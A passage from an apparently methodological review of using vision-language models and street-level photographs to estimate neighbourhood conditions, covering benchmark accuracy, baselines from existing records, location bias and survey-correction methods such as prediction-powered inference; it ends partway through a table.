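The simplest wording is a yes/no question about one object. In *Decoding Neighborhood Environments with Large Language Models*, Cart, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and Grok-2) 1,200 images from two North Carolina counties. They asked whether a sidewalk, streetlight, power line or apartment was visible, and whether the road had one lane or several in each direction. The majority vote of the best three models was more than 88% accurate. Six questions about 1,200 images make 7,200 answers, and the images contained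 1,927 labelled objects, so at most 1,927 of the correct answers were "yes". Answering "no" every time would therefore have been at least 73% accurate. The models clearly did better than that, but 88% is less impressive when compared with 73% than it is alone. One student labelled all the images, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

### Trained classifiers in four Indian cities

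*Validating machine learning–derived built environment measures from Google Street View* (Atshan, Namgung and colleagues, 2025) made a more thorough check than any of these, though not of VLMs. The researchers used two classifiers that they trained on labelled images of Indian roads. One was a detector that counts objects such as cars and pedestrians, and the other was a segmentation network like the one in the Phoenix study. Nobody prompted either model with a question, so the accuracy figures are not direct evidence about GPT-4o or Gemini. The study's design is useful here because it compared the same image-derived indicators with three kinds of benchmark.

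The first was a manual audit, in which two raters independently coded each of 800 sets of Street View images from Chennai, Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai. The intraclass correlation between the model's counts and the raters' (a measure of agreement between numbers, with 1 for a perfect match) was 0.94 for pedestrians and 0.79 for vehicles, but only 0.35 for autorickshaws. High accuracy can be misleading for rare objects such as traffic lights. The model was 96% accurate on these, but the raters had found them in only 18 of 776 image sets, and the model detected about two of those. A model that never reported a traffic light would have been 98% accurate.

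The model agreed less well with the second benchmark, a household survey of ageing whose interviewers had described the surroundings of 408 homes in the four cities. Areas where interviewers reported "some" traffic had 2.3 more vehicles in the images than areas with little or none, but areas with heavy traffic had only 1.2 more. The sidewalk estimates went in the wrong direction, with slightly less sidewalk where interviewers reported poor or average sidewalks than where they reported none. Some of the mismatch is due to scale, because Atshan and colleagues averaged the image results over hexagons of about 0.74 square kilometres and filled gaps with predictions from neighbouring hexagons, while an interviewer described the street outside one house.

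The third was geospatial data. Greenery in the images correlated with a satellite vegetation index at 0.28 in Mumbai and 0.48 in Delhi. A low correlation here doesn't necessarily mean an error, since satellite images show treetops, while photographs taken from a car show trunks, hedges and walls.

A model can therefore look excellent or poor depending on which observer it is compared with. A city that wants to replace its inspectors should compare the model with inspectors who look at the same streets at about the same time. Otherwise, it can't separate the model's errors from differences in place and date.

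### When the raters disagree

For sidewalks, Atshan and colleagues dropped the image sets on which their two raters disagreed, which removed 21.8% of the total. The model was 61% accurate on the rest. Dropping disputed cases is reasonable if the aim is a clean reference to test the model against, but a city would have to classify every street, including those people disagree about.

Mushkani (2026), in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, argues that such disagreement is itself a result and that researchers should report it next to the model's score. Twelve people from community organisations in Montreal described 100 street scenes, half photographs and half synthetic images, on 30 dimensions from seating to overall impression. Seven VLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did the same. Their average scores against the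 human consensus look very poor, ranging from 0.16 to 0.31 out of 1.

The scoring is part of the explanation. The 100 scenes had 230 completed forms in total, so a typical "consensus" rests on two or three people. For questions that allow several answers, Mushkani kept every option that at least half of the annotators ticked. With two annotators, that means anything either of them ticked. The score is the number of options that the model and the consensus share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one person ticks "benches" and the other ticks "benches" and "chairs", a model that answers "benches" scores 0.5, even though it agrees completely with the first person.

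The models scored higher on the dimensions where people agreed more with one another, and most models did better on visible attributes than on appraisals such as overall impression. If people agree on a rating and the models differ from them, the evidence is presumably in the picture and the problem is with the models or the prompt. A low score can't be blamed on the model alone when people disagree among themselves, because there may be no single right answer.

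One way to handle this is to test whether the model differs from people more than they differ from each other, which doesn't require a correct answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text rather than images, applies this test to its own human coders, comparing them with the original expert annotators. It subtracts the average rate of disagreement between pairs of coders from the average rate of disagreement between each coder and the experts. In three datasets it found no sign that the coders differed from the experts more than from one another. The same subtraction would work for a VLM. If three inspectors disagree with each other on 20% of façades and the model disagrees with each of them on 21%, replacing one inspector with the model changes little.

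The test gets easier to pass as inspectors agree less with each other. If they rated "sense of disorder" more or less at random, a model that also answered at random would pass. Passing is therefore meaningful only for items on which people already agree reasonably well.

Yao and colleagues made a similar comparison for housing condition, using the seven people who had rated 1,281 images. The rank correlation between each person's ratings and the average of the other six ranged from 0.74 to 0.81. Before any fine-tuning, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight VLM, reached 0.77 against the average of all seven. After fine-tuning on 500 of the rated images, it reached 0.82 on a held-out set, slightly above the best individual. They conclude that the model is a practical replacement for manual rating.

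That seems fair for sorting ordinary houses. But only 20 of the 1,281 images had the lowest rating, "uninhabitable", and a correlation over the whole set depends very little on them. A housing department that sends out inspectors mainly to find dangerous buildings would need a separate test on many more such buildings.

### Visible conditions and inferred ones

All of this concerns whether a model can match a human observer, who may be right about some neighbourhood conditions and wrong about others.

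A condition is visible if the photograph contains the evidence for it, as with boarded windows, a missing sidewalk or the type of dwelling. If two raters disagree about a visible condition, someone can go and look. Agreement with trained observers is a sensible benchmark for these conditions, and the case for replacing observers is strongest for them.

Other conditions are only correlated with something visible. Yao and colleagues told their models not to infer details that they couldn't reasonably observe, but also asked about energy efficiency. Their prompt defined this by what is visible, so a house has "very low efficiency" if it appears to date from before 1950 and has no visible upgrades. The experts used the same definitions, so their agreement with the models shows that both can apply the rule, but doesn't measure how much heat the house loses. If the owner has insulated the walls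 from the inside, the experts and the models will make the same mistake, which only an energy audit or the heating bills could reveal.

Household income belongs in this group as well, and Yan and colleagues checked observers' judgments of it against survey answers. Of 181 households with incomes below $50,000, virtual observers placed only 30% in a low-income neighbourhood, while interviewers who observed in person placed 51%. A poor household can live in a better-off area, so neither figure could have reached 100%. Both groups did worse at detecting children. Of 57 households that reported having children, virtual observers noticed signs of them at 23% and interviewers at 14%. A VLM that perfectly reproduced a trained observer's judgments would also make these errors.

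This is a strong argument against using human or AI observers to learn about individual households. It is weaker against estimates for whole areas, where many errors average out, and the Phoenix results show that visible cues carry information about poverty. It remains uncertain how far the link between cue and condition holds from place to place. In the Indian study, the number of cars in the images correlated with estimated nitrogen dioxide, an invisible pollutant, at 0.67 in Delhi and Chennai but 0.42 in Kolkata. Someone with only photographs of another city would need pollution measurements from that city to tell how strong the correlation was there, just as they would need some household incomes to check a poverty estimate.

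Some conditions, such as crime, have hardly any visible correlate, so a crime survey has to ask people about it. Yan and colleagues tried to predict whether a household had reported a crime from the seven observed items. The pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of R² for yes/no outcomes, was between 0.02 and 0.05, whether the observations came from Street View or from interviewers at the address.

Models can only partly replace field observers, because a photograph can't record some of what observers report, such as the noise levels and temperature on the Montreal form. How much labour a model saves also depends on why the observer is there. A stand-alone audit like the diabetes study's could cut most of its labour. But an interviewer who has to visit the household anyway can note the state of the building in a minute or two, so a city that keeps its household survey saves little by giving that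 task to a model.

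## The case that photographs add little to data a city already holds

A city that lacks a figure for one neighbourhood usually has figures for the surrounding ones, and often a register or an older survey as well. Sceptics therefore want to compare image estimates with what the city could have estimated without photographs. Tan made that comparison for seven attributes in October 2026. Photographs added useful information about building type and the number of floors in low buildings, but much less about population, house prices, road damage and curb ramps.

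### Accuracy across eleven indicators

The broadest check on accuracy is *CityLens*, presented by Liu and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, which tested 17 VLMs in 17 cities. It compared three ways of getting estimates from the models, and the results were very different. The best results came from having the VLM score visual features, then using a regression to produce the estimate from those scores. The researchers fitted the regression on four fifths of the areas and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every area had been in the test set.

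These are the R² values for the middle-ranking VLM on each indicator, for the best one, and for UrbanVLP, a specialist model for urban images:

| Indicator | Middle VLM | Best VLM | UrbanVLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building height | 0.54 | 0.59 (Gemma3-27B) | 0.81 |
| Commuting by public transport | 0.51 | 0.57 (Gemma3-27B) | 0.55 |
| Commuting alone by car | 0.43 | 0.53 (Gemma3-27B) | 0.45 |
| GDP | 0.45 | 0.52 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) | 0.72 |
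| Population | 0.31 | 0.37 (Mistral-small-3.1-24B) | 0.13 |
| Access to healthcare | 0.27 | 0.31 (Gemini-2.0-Flash) | 0.38 |
| Residents with a degree | 0.20 | 0.31 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B) | 0.42 |
| Life expectancy | 0.16 | 0.26 (Gemma3-12B) | 0.03 |
| Mental health | 0.18 | 0.25 (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 0.40 |
| House price | 0.14 | 0.24 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.56 |
| Violent crime | 0.07 | 0.11 (Llama4-Maverick) | 0.15 |

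The order is roughly what one would expect, since building height is visible and bus stops give some idea of how people get to work, but a street contains little evidence of its residents' mental health. Larger VLMs weren't reliably better. Gemma3-12B beat Gemma3-27B on GDP and life expectancy. UrbanVLP beat the best VLM on seven of the 11 indicators, so the images may contain more information than these VLMs extracted.

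When the VLMs had to estimate an indicator directly from a satellite image and street views, R² was mostly low or negative, even though Liu and colleagues had already excluded every model-indicator pair that scored −0.5 or worse. Many estimates clustered around the city average. One exception was OpenAI's o4-mini, which reached 0.47 for the share of residents with a degree, though its R² for violent crime was negative. Another was house prices, for which R² was consistently above 0.2 when the VLMs answered in money.

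The photographs may contribute little to the house-price result. The prompt names the city, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the VLMs contain rough information about home prices in each one. In an invented example, one city has areas where homes cost $300,000 and $500,000, and another has areas where they cost $900,000 and $1,100,000. A model that ignores the photographs and always answers with the city's average is off by $100,000 in each area. Its R² is 0 within either city but 0.9 across all four areas, because most of the variation in price is between the cities.

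### The neighbour baseline

Researchers can show how much photographs add by also reporting how accurate their predictions are without them, but they seldom do. Tan reviewed 33 studies that predicted building attributes from street-level images and found none that reported a prediction based only on location or on neighbouring buildings.

A neighbour baseline is a prediction of this kind. For population, Tan used the median of the five nearest other areas in the *CityLens* data. If those areas score 3, 4, 4, 6 and 9, the prediction is 4. For roads and buildings, Tan excluded all labels within 50 metres, since these could come from near-duplicate views of the same spot. Tan instead used the city's register for curb ramps and the most common answer for building type, because these were the strongest alternatives tested.

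The three VLMs were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, all of them lightweight models. In these results the VLMs had only the images, without a city name or coordinates:

| Attribute | Measure | Best existing source | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road damage (Beijing) | Balanced accuracy | 72.3% (nearby frames) | 50.4–54.7% |
| Curb ramp (Seattle) | Accuracy | 78.0% (city register) | 52.7–76.0% |
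| Building type | Accuracy | 58.8% (most common type) | 72.2–77.3% |
| Building function (New York) | Accuracy | 56.0% (nearby labels) | 59.0–63.0% |
| Floors, buildings of 1–4 | Within one floor | 59.3% (nearby buildings) | 86.0–92.0% |
| Floors, buildings of 5–14 | Within one floor | 43–44% (nearby buildings) | 40.3–64.2% |
| Floors, buildings of 15 or more | Within one floor | 17–18% (nearby buildings) | 3.4–21.5% |
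| Population | MAE, lower is better | 1.78 (nearby areas) | 2.03–2.65 |
| House price | MAE, lower is better | 0.17–0.24 (nearby areas) | 2.08–2.97 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of damaged cases that a model reports as damaged and the share of undamaged cases that it reports as undamaged. Always answering "no damage" scores 50%, and the VLMs did hardly better, because they found only 5% to 24% of the damage. The neighbour baseline found 55%, and its balanced accuracy was still 64.3% when Tan ignored every label within 400 metres. But cracks and potholes are visible, so the problem is probably more with these VLMs than with the photographs, and a detector trained on labelled road images might do much better.

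In a sample where half the corners had curb ramps, GPT-4o-mini scored within two points of the register at identifying them, while Qwen3.5 Flash did about as well as guessing. Volunteers in a crowdsourcing project supplied the reference labels, so some of the register's apparent errors may be the volunteers' mistakes.

The population errors are large in absolute terms too. Scores run from 0.0 to 9.9 and correspond to an area's percentile rank, so answering 5 for every area would give an average error of about 2.5 if the sampled areas are spread evenly over the scale. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 2.65. The neighbours' 1.78 isn't impressive either, and the gap between it and Qwen3.5 Flash's 2.03 could be due to chance.

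The comparison is also a little unfair to the VLMs. Neighbouring values are already on the right scale, but nobody had calibrated the VLMs' answers to that scale. A city could do so with a modest number of known values. For house prices, much of the gap arises because tracts in the same ZIP code share one price.

Photographs did much better on buildings. Predicting a building's type from nearby buildings was 27.8% accurate, worse than always guessing the most common type, while all three VLMs exceeded 70%. For building function, the VLMs' lead in overall accuracy was small, mostly because residential buildings dominate the sample and nearby buildings predict those well. When Tan gave all 21 functions equal weight, the VLMs scored 24% to 31% and nearby buildings scored 8%. The photographs therefore helped with the rarer functions, though the VLMs still got most of those wrong.

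### Image gain and image advantage

Tan distinguishes two easily confused measures of what a photograph adds. The within-model image gain is how much a VLM's accuracy rises when it receives the photograph as well as other context, such as coordinates or a description. The standalone image advantage measures whether a VLM using only images is more accurate than the best source the city already has, by subtracting that source's accuracy from the VLM's.

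For road damage, adding the photograph to a prompt that already gave the district and coordinates improved balanced accuracy by 0.9 to 4.2 points, but image-only predictions were 18 to 22 points below those from nearby frames. A VLM estimates road damage poorly from coordinates alone, so a photograph can improve its answers and still be less useful than the survey of the next stretch of road. Reporting only the gain would make the photographs look useful and could lead a city to pay for images it didn't need.

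Neither comparison measures what the photograph adds when an analyst uses it together with the neighbours' values. An image estimate can be less accurate than the neighbour baseline and still improve on it, as long as the two make different errors. Suppose the baseline's errors have an SD of 2 points, the image estimate's errors have an SD of 3, and the two are unrelated. The best weighted average of the two then has an error of

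√(2² × 3² / (2² + 3²)) = 1.7 points,

which is better than either alone. Losing to the neighbours on population therefore doesn't prove that the photographs are worthless. In Phoenix, GPT-4o's estimates did improve the prediction of poverty when Howell and colleagues added them to demographic variables. But they didn't set those estimates against the poverty rates of adjoining block groups, which is the comparison that a sceptic would ask for first.

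### Floor counts and the distance to the nearest label

A photograph's usefulness also depends on where it was taken. Tan showed this with floor counts for 448 buildings in seven metropolitan areas. The existing data were other buildings' floor counts from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map that has many floor counts in some districts and almost none in others.

For each building, Tan took the share of VLMs that were right from the photograph and subtracted 1 if the neighbour baseline was also right, or 0 if it was wrong. A regression then related this image advantage to the distance from the nearest labelled building:

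image advantage = β × log₂(distance) + adjustments + error

Tan adjusted for metropolitan area, building height, the distance from camera to building, and the year of the photograph. Because the distance enters as a base-2 logarithm, β is the change in the photograph's advantage each time the distance doubles. β was 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 10.0. From 100 to 800 metres, which is three doublings, the advantage grows by about 17 points. The estimate stayed positive when Tan left out each metropolitan area in turn.

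The neighbour baseline gets worse in a sparsely mapped district because buildings resemble each other less as the distance between them grows. The photograph itself is no better there. A city can calculate the distances between buildings from its existing map before buying any images, and Tan suggests using them to decide where new photographs are worthwhile.

The VLMs' performance against the baseline also varied with building height. They beat it by 27 to 33 points on buildings of one to four floors, but on buildings of 15 or more, GPT-4o-mini was 14 points behind and the other two were slightly ahead. Most of the tall buildings that Tan inspected were photographed at a steep angle or with the roofline outside the frame. A stronger VLM can't count floors that aren't in the picture, but a camera further back might capture them, since the image advantage rose by 9.1 points with each doubling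 of the camera's distance.

### Reading the scene or recognising the place

A VLM can give the right answer for a street because it recognises the city or neighbourhood and draws on what people have written about it. Such an estimate adds little to official data, since it may derive from old official figures and can't reflect changes after the model was trained.

Leaving the location out of the prompt only partly prevents this. Huang, Huang and colleagues, in *AI Sees Your Location*, tested four VLMs on 1,200 images and found that the best named the city for 53.8% of them. Accuracy was substantially higher for economically developed places, so recognition is most likely to help in places that already have good statistics.

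Newer models can also infer a fair amount without any photograph. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility*, gave GPT-5.4 a block group's coordinates and information about the shops, offices and other places in it. The rank correlation between its income estimates and the census figures was 0.36 in Boston, 0.41 in New York and 0.54 in Chicago. The older GPT-4.1 scored somewhat lower in all three cities. So if a newer VLM estimates income from street photographs better than an older one did, part of the improvement may come from what it can infer without the photographs.

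To find out what a VLM relies on, Tan replaced the photographs with ones from elsewhere and kept the rest of the prompt. If the VLM was using the image, its accuracy should fall. This is how far it fell, in percentage points:

| Attribute | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Qwen3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building type | 59 | 67 | 65 |
| Floor count | 35 | 46 | 37 |
| Building function | 17 | 19 | 25 |
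| Curb ramp | 47 | 5 | 5 |
| Road damage | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Population | −3 | 3 | 21 |

The VLMs clearly used the photograph to estimate building type and floor count. For curb ramps, only GPT-4o-mini depended heavily on the photograph, and it was also the only model whose estimates came close to the register. For population, Tan swapped in images from a different city but kept the original city's name in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did about as well as before, and Tan concludes that they appeared to recognise the place instead of using what the image showed.

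That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-4o-mini. Its population MAE was 2.76 when the prompt named the city and 2.65 when it didn't, so the name doesn't seem to have helped either. Both errors are larger than the error of about 2.5 from always giving the middle answer. If the predictions were already no better than a guess, replacing the photographs couldn't make them much worse. Qwen3.5 Flash had the lowest population error of the three models, and its accuracy fell the most when Tan replaced its images, which suggests that it used information from the scene.

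As a check, Tan also tested the VLMs on distance to the nearest hospital, which no photograph of a façade shows. Accuracy was 20.4% with the image and 22.4% with coordinates. For floor count, building type and decade of construction, accuracy was 30 to 37 points higher with the image than with coordinates. If photographs helped the VLMs mainly by revealing the location, they should have helped with hospital distance too, so this is fairly good evidence that the VLMs read building attributes from the buildings themselves.

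### Telling the model where it is

A VLM's rating of a scene can depend on the location named in the prompt as well as on the image. Tan cites *Geographic and perceptual bias in multimodal LLMs*, a 2026 study of more than 200 cities by Kim, Li and others. When the prompt gave the location, the models rated African cities as less wealthy and less beautiful and gave Asian and North American cities higher ratings, although the images were the same.

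In *UrbanFeel*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed VLMs 100 street images with invented locations, telling them that each came from Paris, Milan, Washington, Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur or Cape Town. Most of the models changed their judgements, but in different directions. LLaVA-1.6 and DeepSeek-VL2 tended to become more positive, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL became less positive, and Phi-4 hardly changed.

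GPT-4o judged fewer scenes to be wealthy when it was told that they were in Paris or Milan, sometimes fewer than for Cape Town, so a simple prejudice in favour of rich cities doesn't explain these results. He and colleagues suggest that an ordinary street looks disappointing for Paris. Their evidence doesn't establish that reason, but it shows that the effect depends on both the model and the place, so a city couldn't remove it with one standard correction. According to *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), asking a model to judge from a particular region's viewpoint also shifts its ratings, especially for wealth and safety.

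These experiments can't show which version of the prompt is more accurate, because they used ratings, which have no correct value. Tan's next test used attributes that have correct values.

### Adding a false record

Tan kept the correct photograph but added a false statement to the prompt, worded like an entry in a register. For floor counts, 87% to 99% of the VLMs' answers were then within one floor of the false number. Gemini and Qwen followed the false number most often for tall buildings, where the photograph showed little evidence of the floor count. GPT-4o-mini followed it for buildings of every height.

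For road damage, the false record described a recently resurfaced road with no reported damage. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched it for nearly every frame, and Qwen3.5 Flash's matched it for 42%. GPT-4o-mini's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model rarely reported damage even without the record. The floor counts are more convincing, since VLMs usually count the floors of low buildings correctly from the photograph alone.

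This would be a practical problem for a city that wanted to use photographs to update its registers. If the city gave the VLM the old entry along with the new photograph, the VLM would tend to repeat the old value even when it was outdated. Including the old entry would probably raise accuracy in a test, because most entries are still correct, but the system could miss most of the changes it was meant to find. The city could avoid this by having the VLM answer from the photograph alone and comparing its answer with the register afterwards.

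Accurate text can also raise a score. The New York data on building function include descriptions that sometimes name nearby places. Without a photograph, adding those names raised the VLMs' accuracy by 19 to 23 points, while swapping the address for another made little difference. A high score from a photograph and description together may therefore depend heavily on the description.

### Cities without good records

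But many cities don't have the data that Tan's baselines require. Plenty have nothing like Seattle's register of curb ramps. *Multimodal generative AI for automated pavement condition assessment* tested VLMs on just 261 road segments, all in San Francisco, the only city for which the team could find usable records of measured road conditions.

The neighbour baseline also depends on official data for recent values from the surrounding areas. In Beijing, it worked because a survey vehicle had photographed the adjacent stretches of road and people had labelled the damage. If a city cancelled its household survey and relied on photographs, the neighbours' figures would go out of date too. Tan's results are therefore a good argument against buying photographs to fill a few gaps in a well-maintained dataset, but a weaker one against using them where no such dataset exists, which is where the floor-count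 results suggest photographs are most useful.

Even then, a city with an old census could also reuse each area's last known figure. Neighbourhoods often change slowly, so this could be more accurate than the neighbours' median. Tan doesn't include it among the alternatives.

### Stronger models and trained ones

The other reply is that Tan used lightweight models. Tan acknowledges that a larger VLM could change the balance, and one would probably find more potholes. It is less certain that it would estimate population and income better, because the image may not contain the evidence.

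Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CityRiSE*, retested several VLMs on ten of the *CityLens* indicators, with each indicator converted to a scale from 1 to 10. These are the overall R² values:

| Model | Overall R² |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.12 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.72 |
| CityRiSE, after training | 0.42 |

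Qwen3-VL-235B did worse than the far smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, none of these models is close to the best of late 2026, and a model with a negative R² could still rank neighbourhoods reasonably well.

Training made a much bigger difference. CityRiSE is a VLM trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and the training favours those that earn the highest reward. Its training used only 5,109 examples, just over half of which included an official indicator value. In cities outside the training data, R² was 0.39 for GDP, 0.37 for population and 0.29 for the share of residents with a degree, but −0.64 for commuting by public transport. A city with poor records could therefore use a model trained on data from cities with good records to estimate some indicators with modest accuracy.

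However, the training leaves it unclear whether the gain comes from reading the scene. *CityRiSE* gave the model an extra reward for mentioning the location, so that it would draw on what it knew about the city, such as its average socioeconomic level. It also trained the model to name the city in a photograph. This is a sensible way to improve estimates across many cities, but it encourages the place recognition that Tan was trying to separate from the evidence in the image. *CityRiSE* mainly compares the model with other image-based models, so it doesn't show whether the model would beat the median of five neighbouring areas.

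## The case for combining image estimates with a survey sample

A city can also keep its survey, perhaps a smaller one, and use photographs to make the results more precise. *AI Predictions Cannot Replace Surveys, but May Augment Them*, a conference abstract from August 2026, states this position in its title. Photographs provide estimates for every neighbourhood, but with errors of unknown size. Prediction-powered inference measures those errors and corrects for them using the survey's trustworthy figures for some of the neighbourhoods.

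### Correcting an average

Suppose a city wants the average poverty rate across all its areas. If an area's error is its true rate minus its image estimate, then

average true rate = average image estimate + average error.

The city can calculate the first term from photographs of every area. It can estimate the second by surveying a random sample of areas and averaging the errors there. Adding the two gives the estimator that *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposes for a mean.

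Take again the four invented areas with true poverty rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and image estimates of 30%, 35%, 40% and 45%. The image estimates average 37.5%, and the true average is 25%. If the city can afford to survey two areas, there are six pairs it might draw:

| Surveyed areas | Survey alone | Average error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15% | −17.5 | 20% |
| A and C | 20% | −15 | 22.5% |
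| A and D | 25% | −12.5 | 25% |
| B and C | 25% | −12.5 | 25% |
| B and D | 30% | −10 | 27.5% |
| C and D | 35% | −7.5 | 30% |

Both methods give 25% on average over the six draws, but the corrected estimate is never more than 5 points off, while the survey alone can be off by 10.

The correction is valid even if the model is poor. If a VLM overestimated every area by 20 points, the surveyed areas would show the same error, and the correction would remove it. If it gave random estimates, its errors would vary a lot from area to area. The corrected average would be imprecise but still right on average, and the confidence interval would be wide enough to reflect that. This holds because the surveyed areas are chosen at random, so the city doesn't need to know how GPT-4o produces its estimates.

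Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator", as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. Their paper extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning model. In one test, on deforestation in the Amazon, they needed 21 checked parcels of land to detect forest loss with satellite-based predictions, and 35 without. In a test on health insurance, predictions reduced the number of people needed by a smaller proportion, from 6,653 to 5,569.

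### How much precision the photographs add

The standard error of the corrected average is

√(variance of the errors / n + variance of the image estimates / N),

where n is the number of surveyed areas and N the number with photographs. Imagine a city with 1,145 areas, as many as in the Phoenix study, which surveys 100 of them at random. True poverty rates have an SD of 12 points, so the survey alone gives a standard error of 12/√100, or 1.2 points.

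Now add image estimates with an R² of 0.60, and assume that they are calibrated, meaning that areas with an estimate of 30% really do average 30%. The image estimates then account for 60% of the variance of 144, which is 86.4, and the errors for the other 57.6. The standard error falls to

√(57.6/100 + 86.4/1,145) = 0.81.

To get that from a survey alone, the city would have to visit about 221 areas. The gain shrinks quickly as R² falls:

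| R² | Earlier result with this R² | Standard error | Areas a survey alone would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Hypothetical | 0.51 | 560 |
| 0.60 | GPT-4o, poverty in Phoenix | 0.81 | 221 |
| 0.40 | GPT-4o, tree canopy in Phoenix | 0.96 | 157 |
| 0.24 | Best VLM, house prices in *CityLens* | 1.06 | 128 |
| 0.11 | Best VLM, violent crime in *CityLens* | 1.14 | 111 |
| 0 | Random answers | 1.20 | 100 |

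For a measure like violent crime, the city would process nearly 20,000 photographs (17 per area) to avoid surveying 11 areas, so it would probably do better to survey those areas.

Predictions on the wrong scale can even make the estimate less precise. If the image estimates had the same 12-point spread as the true rates but a correlation with them of only 0.3, the standard error would rise from 1.2 to more than 1.4. The interval would still be valid, but the city would get a narrower one from the survey alone.

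*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement called PPI++ that largely solves this problem. It multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data, and a weight of 0 means using the survey alone. In large samples, the result is never less precise than the survey alone. In small samples, estimating the weight adds some noise. For normally distributed data, the predictions help only if their correlation with the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of surveyed areas. This threshold is 0.10 with 100 areas and 0.24 with 20.

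The example also assumes that the survey finds each area's true rate, but in practice the survey's figure for each area has sampling error too. If that error were 9 points, the standard error would be 1.5 points for the survey alone and 1.21 with the photographs. Adding the photographs would then be equivalent to surveying about 154 areas without them, instead of 221. Interviewing more households in each area would reduce this part of the error, but better photographs would not.

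### Evidence from maps and videos

The same correction works for regression coefficients, which matter more for policy evaluation than averages do. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, tested it on maps that machine-learning models had produced mainly from satellite images. An analyst first fits the regression to the map values everywhere. The analyst then fits it twice on a random sample, once with true values and once with map values, and adds the difference to the first result:

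corrected coefficient = map coefficient + (true-value coefficient in the sample − map coefficient in the sample)

In two of their four regressions, on house prices and forest cover in the United States, Lu and colleagues had the true values for every location, so they could check the method's estimates. They gave the method only 500 of those values. The 95% intervals from the maps alone missed six of the seven true coefficients, with biases from −18.9% to +64.3%, while the corrected intervals contained all seven. Across the four regressions, matching the precision of the corrected estimates using only a random sample would have required a sample 1.2 to 16.7 times as large.

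They also simulated maps with known faults. One population map had an R² of 0.92 against the truth, but its values levelled off in dense places, and using it nearly doubled the estimated relation between population and forest cover. GPT-4o's poverty estimates for Phoenix had a much lower R², so their close match on the redlining effect may not hold in another city.

A city could correct that redlining effect in the same way, but a simple random sample would include far too few redlined block groups to measure the VLM's errors there. Only 27 of the 1,145 block groups were redlined, so a sample of 100 would contain two or three of them. The city would have to sample redlined areas at a higher rate and weight the results to compensate.

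*Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* (Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method and reaches a similar conclusion about labels from generative models. Even small errors in a highly accurate system can cause substantial bias and invalid confidence intervals. When labels were 90% accurate, intervals that ignored the errors performed poorly, while a few hundred human labels were enough to correct the intervals.

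Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, applied prediction-powered inference to VLM labels of videos. They had GPT-4o-mini label the sentiment of characters in 900 clips from the sitcom *Friends*, then tested whether main characters express negative sentiment more often than supporting ones. They do according to the human labels, which give a coefficient of 0.27. The most accurate model setup, which used only the transcript, gave −0.43, a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. Prediction-powered inference changed the coefficient to 0.19, much closer to the human-label result. This correction would have kept an analyst from drawing the wrong conclusion, but its interval, from −1.0 to 1.5, was too wide to show which group expresses negative sentiment more often.

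Their second task shows that the correction can make an estimate worse when the model is already right. GPT-4o-mini sorted TikTok videos by hashtag with an accuracy above 80%. It put the share of "funny videos" at 10.7% when the true share was 5.0%, and the correction improved this to 7.0%. For anime, the uncorrected 4.0% was already close to the true 4.4%, and the correction moved it to 6.8%. Both corrected intervals contained the true share. A city can't tell in advance which of its indicators the model already estimates well, so it has to accept some added noise in exchange for protection against large errors.

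*Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which images people should label. With a moderate budget or few quantities to estimate, favouring images that the model's predictions marked as important worked best. With many quantities or very few labels, choosing images uniformly at random and using the predictions for the correction worked better. Most cities would want many indicators from one sample, which favours a plain random sample. This is also easier to explain.

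None of these tests used street photographs to estimate neighbourhood conditions. The conference abstract is closer in subject, since it applies the method to two US household surveys, one on health and one on social attitudes. It reports larger effective sample sizes, but its predictions use population-level information from the ACS, so official data supplied both the true values and the inputs to the predictions.

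### A figure for each area

Prediction-powered inference improves a citywide average but doesn't correct the figure for any particular area, which is what a city needs to hand out grants. Statisticians have a separate set of methods for this, called small-area estimation. The standard one is the Fay-Herriot model of 1979, which takes a weighted average of an area's own survey estimate and a prediction for that area:

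combined estimate = γ × survey estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction

γ = (model error)² / ((model error)² + (survey error)²)

Here the survey error is the standard error of the area's survey estimate, and the model error is the typical distance between an area's true value and its prediction. The prediction comes from a regression across areas, and this is where an image estimate would enter:

prediction = a + b × image estimate + c × other records

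Statisticians fit a, b and c to the survey estimates, so the regression puts the image estimates on the survey's scale. In Phoenix, the gap between redlined and ideal areas was 48 points in the benchmark and 16 in GPT-4o's estimates, so b would be around 3.

In two hypothetical areas, the survey estimate is 40% and the prediction is 28%, with a model error of 12 points. This error is slightly smaller than the 14-point error in Phoenix.

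| Survey error | Weight on survey (γ) | Combined estimate | Error of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
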